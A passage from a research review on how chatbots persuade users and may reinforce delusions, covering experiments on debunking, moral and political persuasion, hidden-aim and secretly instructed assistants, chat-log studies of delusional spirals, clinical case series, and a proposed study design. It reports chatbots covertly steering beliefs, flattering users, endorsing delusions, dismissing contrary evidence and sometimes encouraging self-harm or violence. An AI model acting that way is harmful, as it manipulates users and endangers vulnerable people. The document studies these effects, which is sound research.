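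People's willingness to speak publicly changed less than their private beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok raised that share by less than 9 points when they promoted a theory, and neither rise was statistically significant. Osler suggested that a chatbot's company might make people more likely to act on a belief, but here a chatbot strengthened beliefs considerably without much effect on posting, which is only one mild kind of action.

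### Dense information and its cost in accuracy

A much larger study, led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive about politics. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises the work. Almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of nearly half a million of the chatbots' claims.

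Replies packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and certain prompts added 27%. These gains are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 6 points, a 51% gain would bring the shift to about 9 points. Making the models larger had little effect. Giving them personal information about the user helped much less than training or prompting, which fits the small difference personalisation made in Jiang and colleagues' debates.

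The more information the chatbots included, the less accurate it tended to be, but this doesn't show that the errors persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones, so that persuasiveness and error rise together. The conspiracy experiments support this reading, since GPT-4o debunked almost as well when instructed to be accurate. Being accurate seems to reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness most when the evidence is against the position it has to defend.

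This research makes it less likely that a chatbot must agree with users or flatter them to influence them. Facts and arguments also seemed to matter more than praise in the earlier experiments with agreeable chatbots, so a chatbot can apparently strengthen or oppose a user's view by the same means.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

Moral values might be harder to change than opinions about policy, because they are closely tied to how people see themselves. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-4o. One was given deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other utilitarian principles, under which the best act is the one that does the most good overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots,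 chosen at random, and judged each one again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

The researchers estimated the two moral inclinations separately, so a person could score high on both. The groups started out alike. After the conversations, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 SD higher on deontological inclination than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 SD higher on utilitarian inclination. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for without significantly weakening the other. Mirroring can't explain these differences, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot.

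Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 SD and 0.73 SD. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the first difference had shrunk by about 40% and the second by about 25%. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Memory is less likely to explain the whole effect, though, because in a second experiment the change in moral inclinations carried over to how people evaluated social and political policies.

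Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, ran a smaller experiment in which the chatbot always argued against the user's first answer. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone rated an act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they rated it below. For half of each person's scenarios, a neutral chatbot instead discussed something with no moral content.

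When the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the control scenarios hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation, so the data show only that the effect lasted.

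Extreme first answers tend to become milder anyway, and this chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, so some of the change might have happened without it. The control scenarios are an imperfect check on this because their ratings started near the middle and had less room to drift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

The conversations had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Their preferences shifted overall immediately afterwards, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later (p = 0.62). A separate analysis did find a delayed increase in severity when the chatbot had argued for strictness. Changing someone's judgment of an act evidently doesn't always change how severely they want it punished.

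### Influence that users may not notice

Both of these moral experiments involved open argument about the question the researchers later asked. A company or a political group might prefer to hide its purpose. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hidden aims in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, with 1,035 people in the US and UK who wanted everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o with a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on it or encouraging them to hand over data. Others talked to a version with a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim.

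A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person's belief moved in the harmful direction. Doubling the odds less than doubles the number of people who move. If half of them would have moved that way anyway, for example, the share would rise to two thirds. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

The researchers also ran the conversations through existing automated tests for manipulation and persuasion. Most of the scores did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the strongest correlation was 0.14. A reader who looks for manipulative language in a transcript may therefore learn little about whether the conversation changed the user's mind. This is another reason to measure w in people rather than infer it from the replies.

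A chatbot can also sway people by appealing to particular values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss American defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate facts, but one framed them in favour of lower spending, one in favour of higher spending, and one neutrally. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing.

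Some participants moved away from the chatbot's position. According to Wise and colleagues, a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured lower spending, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured higher spending. If opposition regularly hardened people's views, a chatbot could push its users' views further apart by disagreeing with them, and w would effectively be negative. But the researchers call the study exploratory, and they had to exclude 178 of the 514 people they recruited. This could distort the comparison if people were more likely to leave when they disliked what the chatbot said. In the larger experiments, people on average moved towards the chatbot's position even when it opposed their own.

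The influence of writing assistants, which suggest text as a person types, may be even harder to notice, because the user hasn't asked for an opinion and an accepted suggestion becomes part of their own argument. Teng and colleagues cite a recent study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning label about sycophancy also didn't reliably protect people.

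### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In all of the experiments above, the researchers set up the conversation or writing task, whereas people at home choose what to talk about. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could bring instructions and preferences from the chatbot they already used.

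For the first four weeks, everyone used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
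- For 1,106 people, it had no such instruction.
- For 632 people, it also had no such instruction, but after the eight weeks a different chatbot openly argued against their view in a single conversation.

The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to wait until the user was discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into everyday conversations about money and work. They paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

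Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the experiment. The assistant sometimes mentioned the policy without taking its assigned side, so only 44% of the group saw it argue that side at least once.

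Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This effect was barely statistically significant in the planned one-sided test, and it was not significant in any weekly survey. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a vote on payments of $1,500 a month and estimated that the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1.

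People noticed even this restrained approach. Compared with the control group, the treated group was 0.13 SD more inclined to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. This casts some doubt on Teng and colleagues' conclusion that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. They based that conclusion on ratings of how likable and convincing the chatbots were, and such ratings may miss suspicions that people would report if asked directly.

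### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

Influence per conversation is how far a person moves when a persuasive conversation takes place. Influence in ordinary use also depends on how often such conversations happen and how long their effects last. For a given period,

average effect on everyone = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Among the people who answered the final survey, being in the treated group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on the people reached, assuming the secret instruction affected people only through those arguments.

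The fact that some people never heard the hidden argument therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference between hidden and open persuasion. The remaining factor of about five comes from a smaller effect on the people who did hear it. Timing seems to explain part of this, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the treated group might have heard the argument weeks before the final survey.

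| | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, whole treated group | 0.034 SD |
| Hidden persuasion, people reached | 0.068 SD |
| Hidden persuasion, people reached, among those with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 SD |

Taken at face value, each step in the table accounts for a two- to threefold difference. The first step reflects reach, the second probably reflects fading, and the last reflects how much weaker a passing remark is than a sustained argument. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words of text that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third row is the least certain, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent conversation, and Velez and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data.

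An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had a secret instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and an instruction to be balanced with the rest. The secret instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income. It was just as well hidden, but this time participants were certain to discuss the subject. Secrecy itself therefore doesn't prevent a chatbot from persuading people.

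The effect also faded, to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. It declined much faster than the reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found, which lasted two months. A belief about a specific event may stay changed once someone has learned a fact that contradicts it, whereas people hear new things about social media every day.

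More exposure to the argument didn't move opinions further in the main experiment. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have an opening to make the argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest. But with effects this small, the effect of about one extra passing remark would be very hard to detect.

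### What this leaves open about amplification

The result is good evidence that a company would struggle to change its users' political views quietly, one remark at a time. It says much less about whether chatbots amplify what people already believe, because this assistant argued against its users. In the averaging model, a chatbot that takes the mirror image of each user's position has r = −1, so the amplification factor is

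g = 1 − w + w·r = 1 − 2w

This can't exceed 1 for any positive weight. The experiment could therefore show convergence or no change, but it could show divergence only if people reacted against the arguments. The open conversation brought the two sides closer together, moving supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD.

Everyone in the experiment also used a chatbot for the full eight weeks. If the unmodified assistant gradually strengthened people's existing opinions, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would largely cancel out the effect. Measuring it would require a control group that didn't use a chatbot.

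An agreeable chatbot can reach people more easily than one with its own agenda, which has to wait for a chance to raise its views and may annoy the user when it does. The agreeable chatbot only has to respond when the user brings up a belief. People also tend to prefer agreeable chatbots to neutral or critical ones, whereas the hidden opposition made participants slightly less willing to keep using the assistant.

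The subject of the conversations matters just as much. Each person in the treated group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, of which only about two mentioned basic income. Someone who discussed a suspicion about their colleagues with a chatbot every day would have 56 conversations about it in the same period. The low exposure in the experiment reflects how seldom ordinary users raise one particular policy, and it doesn't apply to people who keep returning to a belief they care about.

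The effect of the social media conversations fell by half roughly every four weeks. If one conversation shifts a person's view by 0.01 SD and every shift fades at this rate, the total shift from a conversation every four weeks would never exceed 0.02 SD. With daily conversations, it would reach about 0.3 SD after eight weeks and eventually level off at about 0.4 SD. A chatbot whose effect is too small to detect in a single conversation could therefore have a substantial effect on someone who talks to it daily about the same thing.

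That calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation has as much effect as the first. The fiftieth could have less effect, because the user has heard all the arguments before, or more, if the user has stopped hearing any others. An experiment in which people hear a passing remark once or twice in two months can't show which is true.

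## Chat logs and clinical cases

Researchers can't ethically assign people to months of conversation about a private revelation or a suspicion, so the evidence on such conversations comes from chat logs, which contain little about the user's health, and medical notes, which seldom include the conversation.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Journalists who had investigated their cases referred a few more. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

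Of the chats whose model could be identified, 81% used GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067, and one person's logs made up 31% of all the messages.

The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, which they call codes, and had a Gemini model check every message against them. The table gives the average of the participants' individual rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate it.

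| | User's messages | Chatbot's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Talks of awakening, emergence or similar themes | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Affirms or encourages the user | Not applicable | 65.0% |
| Gives the user or the chat grand significance | Not applicable | 37.5% |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy (another passage in the paper gives the figure as above 80%). The codes for sycophancy include summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do.

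Some of these rates are probably too high. When people checked samples of the model's labels, most of them agreed with 9 of the 12 labels for a chatbot endorsing a delusion, but with only 4 of the 13 for giving grand significance. The raters also often disagreed with each other about grand significance.

The chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, but this doesn't show amplification (r above 1). The code records only whether a message contains an endorsement, and chatbots tend to write at length while users often send a few words. A user who believes a delusion may type only "go on", which doesn't count as an endorsement.

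After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds. If the usual chance were 30%, for example, it would rise to about 76%. The odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds. However, the usual odds are for the logs as a whole, and a romantic message usually comes from a conversation that is already romantic, so the chatbot may have been just as affectionate before it.

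Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. They tended to run longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have abilities it lacked. Moore and colleagues suggest these topics could cause overuse or result from it. Their analysis adjusts for how far through the conversation a message came, but not for how attached the user already was.

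The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed thoughts of violence. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. They discouraged violence after only 17% of the messages about violence and encouraged it after 33%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.) These percentages are based on very few people, since only three participants sent more than four messages about suicide or self-harm and only two sent more than four about violence. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

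### Who led whom

If chatbots only mirror their users, a delusion should appear in the user's messages first, and the chatbot's replies should not affect what the user writes next. Moore and colleagues' summaries of the logs suggest that the order varied. One user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence, and so seems to have introduced the theme. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot invented a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together. A third came to believe they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly.

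The hardest case for the mirror account to explain is a user who had doubts about their own ideas on AI sentience. The user showed the chatbot articles and reports from acquaintances that contradicted those ideas. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked to suppress. If it had only been mirroring the user, it would have expressed some of the same doubt. These are one-paragraph summaries by researchers who were looking for harm, but they fit the co-author account better than the mirror account.

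Mehta and colleagues, whose two-way model of the same logs came up earlier, estimated how strongly each side's delusional messages predict later ones. In their model, every such message gives a push to the messages that follow, and the push fades:

push after n turns = β·e^(−λn)

β is the push's initial strength, λ is how fast it fades, and n counts the recipient's turns. The pushes from all earlier messages add up to the change in the logarithm of the odds that the next message endorses a delusion, so a single push multiplies those odds by e^(push). The paper's estimates for the average participant imply the following multipliers.

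| Influence | Next message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |

When a chatbot endorsed a delusion, the odds that the user's next message would endorse one rose by about 70%. A user's endorsement had a much larger immediate effect on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence, while the chatbot's influence on users lasts longer. That is correct, but the chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two only when both are close to zero.

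Averaged over the logs, the chatbots influenced users (0.38 on the logarithmic scale) more than users influenced the chatbots (0.24), though the margins of error overlap. The difference arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often. But per message, the users had more total influence.

The most distinctive result is the chatbot's influence on itself, which averaged 1.09. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. This fits Luthra's guess that a model's earlier approval outweighs a brief correction. If so, reducing a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user would not be enough, because the chatbot would also have to recover from what it had already written.

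However, both the flywheel and the loop have more ordinary explanations. A conversation that stays on one subject for an hour will contain runs of similar messages from both sides, even if neither side influences the other. The labelling method may also have created some of the apparent influence. The model that labelled each message could read the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the model more likely to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional.

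The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not which one. They show when one endorsement followed another, but not whether the user or the chatbot first suggested that the user was a prophet or that a company was watching them. Finding that out would require tracing each idea back to the message where it first appeared.

### A week of ordinary conversations

Moore and colleagues' participants came forward because something had gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead used a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers didn't read them directly.

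One of the things they measured was reality distortion potential, meaning that the chatbot's replies could leave the user with false beliefs about the world. The scale had four levels:

- None: the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
- Mild: it flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass.
- Moderate: it validates questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions or gives biased information.
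- Severe: it confirms a delusional belief, such as a government plot against the user, or makes information up.

Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

The scale mostly measures the chatbot's replies, which a user may ignore, so the researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a supposed conspiracy. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those affected said they still held the belief rather than expressing regret. The true rate could be higher, because people who adopt a distorted belief or act on one may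 never tell the chatbot.

The true rate could also be lower than 0.076%. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the reported rate.

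A rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people are affected. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the severe ones fell at random, about a third of users would have at least one within a year. If the severe ones instead happened mostly to people who return to the same delusion every day, the share of users affected would be tiny. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so we can't use their data to distinguish these possibilities.

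Validation was the most common way the chatbot could distort a user's view of reality. Unjustified precision about things nobody could know came next, and outright fabrication was rare. Validation ranks high partly because the scale counts validating a false belief as distortion. But the scale also counts fabrication, so the difference in how often the two occurred is still informative. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which the chatbot can usually judge only from the user's account.

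In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange continued. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, Claude supplied it, and the user built on the answer. Some users began by suspecting they were being watched and ended up believing in an organised network of relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies. Users rarely tested their beliefs against outside evidence. The amplifier account predicts this pattern, but users also did much to escalate their own beliefs. Without knowing what the same people would have concluded alone, one can't tell how much of the escalation the chatbot caused.

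Among more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe distortion potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, probably because many already regretted it. A company that trained a model on these ratings without other checks could therefore reward it for misleading people who never find out. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated franker replies, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

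Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe problems of every kind the researchers studied became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers don't know why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### What psychiatrists have seen

Doctors can check whether a person was ill and when the illness began, which usually can't be determined from chat logs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who became psychotic while using a chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a young woman who had worked on language models and hoped that a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy",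 and that she was "at the edge of something".

She had also gone several nights without sleep. Lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis or be an early sign of it, so even a case with a chat log and no psychiatric history doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. A predisposition that has never caused symptoms is also very hard to rule out.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and two colleagues proposed a way of sorting such cases in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play:

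- Catalyst: it sets off new symptoms.
- Amplifier: it makes existing symptoms worse.
- Co-author: it helps to build the delusional story.
- Object: it is what the delusion is about, as when someone believes that ChatGPT is controlling them.

"Amplifier" here describes the course of an illness and doesn't imply an r above 1. A chatbot that only repeated a patient's fears might count as an amplifier if the patient took the repetition as confirmation and became more certain.

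In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues applied these categories at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022. They judged that 28 (0.013%) had "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. The term isn't an official diagnosis.

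For the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT", kept the patients with a psychotic illness, and had three raters read the notes. This left 73 people in three groups. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?"), gives the figure for those whose chatbot use seemed harmless.

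| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Chatbot use with no apparent ill effect | 17 | 18% |

The raters seldom took a first episode to mean that the chatbot had made a healthy person ill. They classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, as the object of the delusion in about six and, according to Lee, as a catalyst in only three. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggested to Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because their experiences are strange and they are "hungry for answers". Someone who has lived with schizophrenia for years may already have an explanation for such experiences and a doctor to ask about them.

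The 17 patients with harmless use are the most useful comparison, because they had both a psychotic illness and access to a chatbot. But the raters' reasoning could have produced some of the difference. A rater can attribute a relapse to the illness when the patient has a long history of psychosis, but in a first episode the rater is more tempted to blame a chatbot mentioned in the notes.

The roles are uncertain too, since nobody has validated the rating system for clinical use. The raters also worked from medical notes, which are likely to record what a patient believes but not who thought of it. They apparently classified hardly any chatbots as co-authors, whereas Moore and colleagues found joint theories and stories throughout their logs.

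Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that this model was known for its sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular contributed to the cases, because more than half of the study period fell after the release, many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to ask about chatbot use.

The 0.013% figure is probably too low, because the search could find only patients whose doctors had mentioned AI in their notes. It is also a share of everyone who received mental health care, most of whom never have psychosis. Moore and colleagues cite a similar review of notes from another large psychiatric service, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

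Torous expected a wave of such patients at his own clinic, but told Harvard (2026) that it never came. His experience can be consistent with Vanderbilt's 28 cases in 40 months. That is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, so a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none for a long time.

The psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who has treated such patients, also thinks that chatbots intensify an existing vulnerability. That fits the Vanderbilt ratings, but clinicians see only the people who became ill. If chatbots calm some vulnerable users or persuade them to seek help early, those users may never reach a hospital, and clinical records would make chatbots look more harmful to vulnerable people than they are.

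### Illness that leads to heavy use

People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from others and search for hidden meanings. Each of these could lead to long nights with a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who helped report the young woman's case, described this to López González as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which it is unclear whether the chatbot use or the psychosis came first.

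Reverse causation of this kind could produce a strong association even if chatbots were harmless. For example, 100 people in a population of a million might be developing psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots. If half of them became heavy chatbot users because they couldn't sleep, compared with 5% of everyone else, there would be 50 cases among about 50,000 heavy users and 50 among about 950,000 other people. Psychosis would then be about 19 times as common among the heavy users.

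The order of messages in a chat log helps only a little in telling whether the chatbot amplified a user's delusion. If the delusion grows after the chatbot endorses it, the illness may have been getting worse anyway. We would need to know how the same person would have fared over the same weeks without the chatbot, or with one that disagreed, and no log contains that information.

Another problem is that participants were chosen because they were harmed, so Mehta and colleagues' estimate of how strongly chatbots influence users is probably higher than it would be for users in general. Someone who mentions a strange idea, receives an enthusiastic reply and forgets the idea the next day would have no reason to join a support group, and Moore and colleagues would have excluded their log if it showed no delusion. The remaining logs come from people for whom the idea persisted.

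Researchers also can't tell from these logs whether sycophancy distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones. Chatbots affirmed these 19 people in 65% of messages, but they might affirm contented users just as often. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, yet its users' choices converged. To find out how harmful conversations differ, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

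### Why experiments would miss the rare cases

Opposed users can converge on average while a small minority move far apart, as an earlier example showed. Severe cases this rare would barely change the average. If the 0.076% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated severe each doubled the gap between opposed users, Conlon and Schwardmann's cautious estimate of the amplification factor would rise only from 0.85 to 0.851.

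At that rate, an experiment in which 3,000 people each had one conversation would include about two severe ones, and probably fewer if the researchers chose the subject. Two people would be too few to study, even if someone noticed them.

The clinical cases involve different kinds of people from the experiments, as well as different conversations. Most participants in an experiment on stock funds or gun control sleep normally, talk to friends and care little whether the chatbot praises or criticizes them. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may have lost all three of these protections.

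## How to design a test that separates reflection from influence

A single experiment could measure how closely the chatbot followed its users, how far the users followed the chatbot, and what the same users would have thought without it. None of the experiments described so far measured all three on one scale. The design below uses the congestion charge as its example and the earlier scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour). Researchers have already tried most of its parts, but the combination is a proposal.

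### People on both sides

If the experiment includes only people on one side, we can't tell whether a chatbot amplifies views or pushes everyone the same way, as the averaging model showed. The experiment therefore needs supporters and opponents of the charge, and some neutral people.

Question wording can also shift answers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK to respond to statements on three topics, with a random half seeing negated versions. On two topics, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, people who saw the positive version expressed more support. Half the participants should therefore rate a statement in favour of the charge and half a statement against it.

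### What would have happened anyway

The tendency of extreme answers to become milder by themselves is called regression to the mean. To see how large it can be, suppose each answer is a settled view plus a momentary error. If settled views have an SD of 2 points and errors an SD of 1, the settled part accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the variance. Call this share λ. With no outside influence,

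expected second answer = group average + λ × (first answer − group average)

If the average is zero, people who first answer +4 will average +3.2 the second time, even without a chat. If they talk to a chatbot that amplifies views (g = 1.1), they will average 1.1 × 3.2, or about +3.5. This is more extreme than the no-chat control group's +3.2, but without that comparison, the drop from +4 would look like moderation.

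Regression to the mean is sometimes small. In an experiment for *Just the facts*, everyone initially rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100, with an average of about 81. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory with a chatbot and by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject. The unrelated subject was chosen at random from firefighters, American medicine, and cats versus dogs, so the result didn't depend on one arbitrary choice. Regression to the mean could be larger when weeks separate the two ratings, because people who answer again within the hour may remember their first answer.

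But a comparison group that chats about cats doesn't show how thinking about the charge affects people's certainty. Someone who spends ten minutes explaining an opinion may find better reasons for it, or notice how few they have. A second comparison group should therefore write down its reasons for as long as the others chat. If this group becomes as certain as those who discussed the charge with the chatbot, the extra certainty may not have come from the chatbot's replies.

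*Just the facts* partly tests whether writing about a belief changes it. Most participants described their evidence before they first rated the theory, but one group gave the rating first. The average ratings were 80.5 and 82.5, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing the description apparently had little effect, but a short description is much less than ten minutes of argument.

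### Setting the reflection rate and the default

An ordinary chatbot's position depends on what the user writes, so a link between the chatbot's view and the user's doesn't show which caused the other. Researchers can break this link with random assignment. Each participant first reports a view, b0, and the program then instructs the chatbot to argue for the position c + r·b0, with r and c chosen at random. In this example, r is either 0 or 1.2 and c is either −1 or +1, which makes four versions of the chatbot.

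| Version | Position it argues to a user at −2 | To a user at 0 | To a user at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0, c = −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| r = 0, c = +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| r = 1.2, c = −1 | −3.4 | −1 | +1.4 |
| r = 1.2, c = +1 | −1.4 | +1 | +3.4 |

If participants' own views lie between −3 and +3, every position stays on the scale.

A user at +2 is randomly assigned to hear either +1.4 or +3.4 from the versions with r = 1.2. If the people who hear +3.4 end up 0.4 points higher than those who hear +1.4, a 2-point difference in what they heard moved them 0.4 points, so w is 0.2. The versions with r = 0 give a separate estimate of w. A lower w for the agreeable versions would be much better evidence that people discount agreement than comparisons between frequent and infrequent AI users, who also differ in other ways.

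Researchers have varied r and c, but not independently. Song and colleagues' reinforcing, opposing and balanced chatbots correspond roughly to r = 1, −1 and 0. Wise and colleagues varied something like c with three framings of defence spending.

There is also a precedent for measuring the two separately in a chatbot's replies. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) puts each question to a model twice, with prompts that request opposite stances, and scores both replies from −4 to +4. It then separates how strongly the model's own position shows, whichever stance the prompt requested, from how strongly the reply follows the request. The same idea works for users' views. If m₊ is the position the chatbot expresses to a user at +b, and m₋ the position it expresses to a user at −b, then

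c = (m₊ + m₋)/2 and r = (m₊ − m₋)/(2b)

If a chatbot's stance equals c + r × the user's stance, a chatbot that expresses +1 to a user at +2 and −2 to a user at −2 has c = −0.5 and r = 0.75. A request for a stance is a stronger cue than a user's opinion, so figures from one kind of prompt shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of the other.

### Replies meant for somebody else

A chatbot might influence people through what it writes, or through the experience of getting an answer to their own points. To separate these, the researchers would have some participants each read a conversation between the ordinary chatbot and an earlier user who held the same view. Both people would see the same replies, but the chatbot would have been responding only to the earlier user. If their views change equally, the content probably caused the change. If only the earlier user's view changes, taking part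 in the conversation contributed to the effect.

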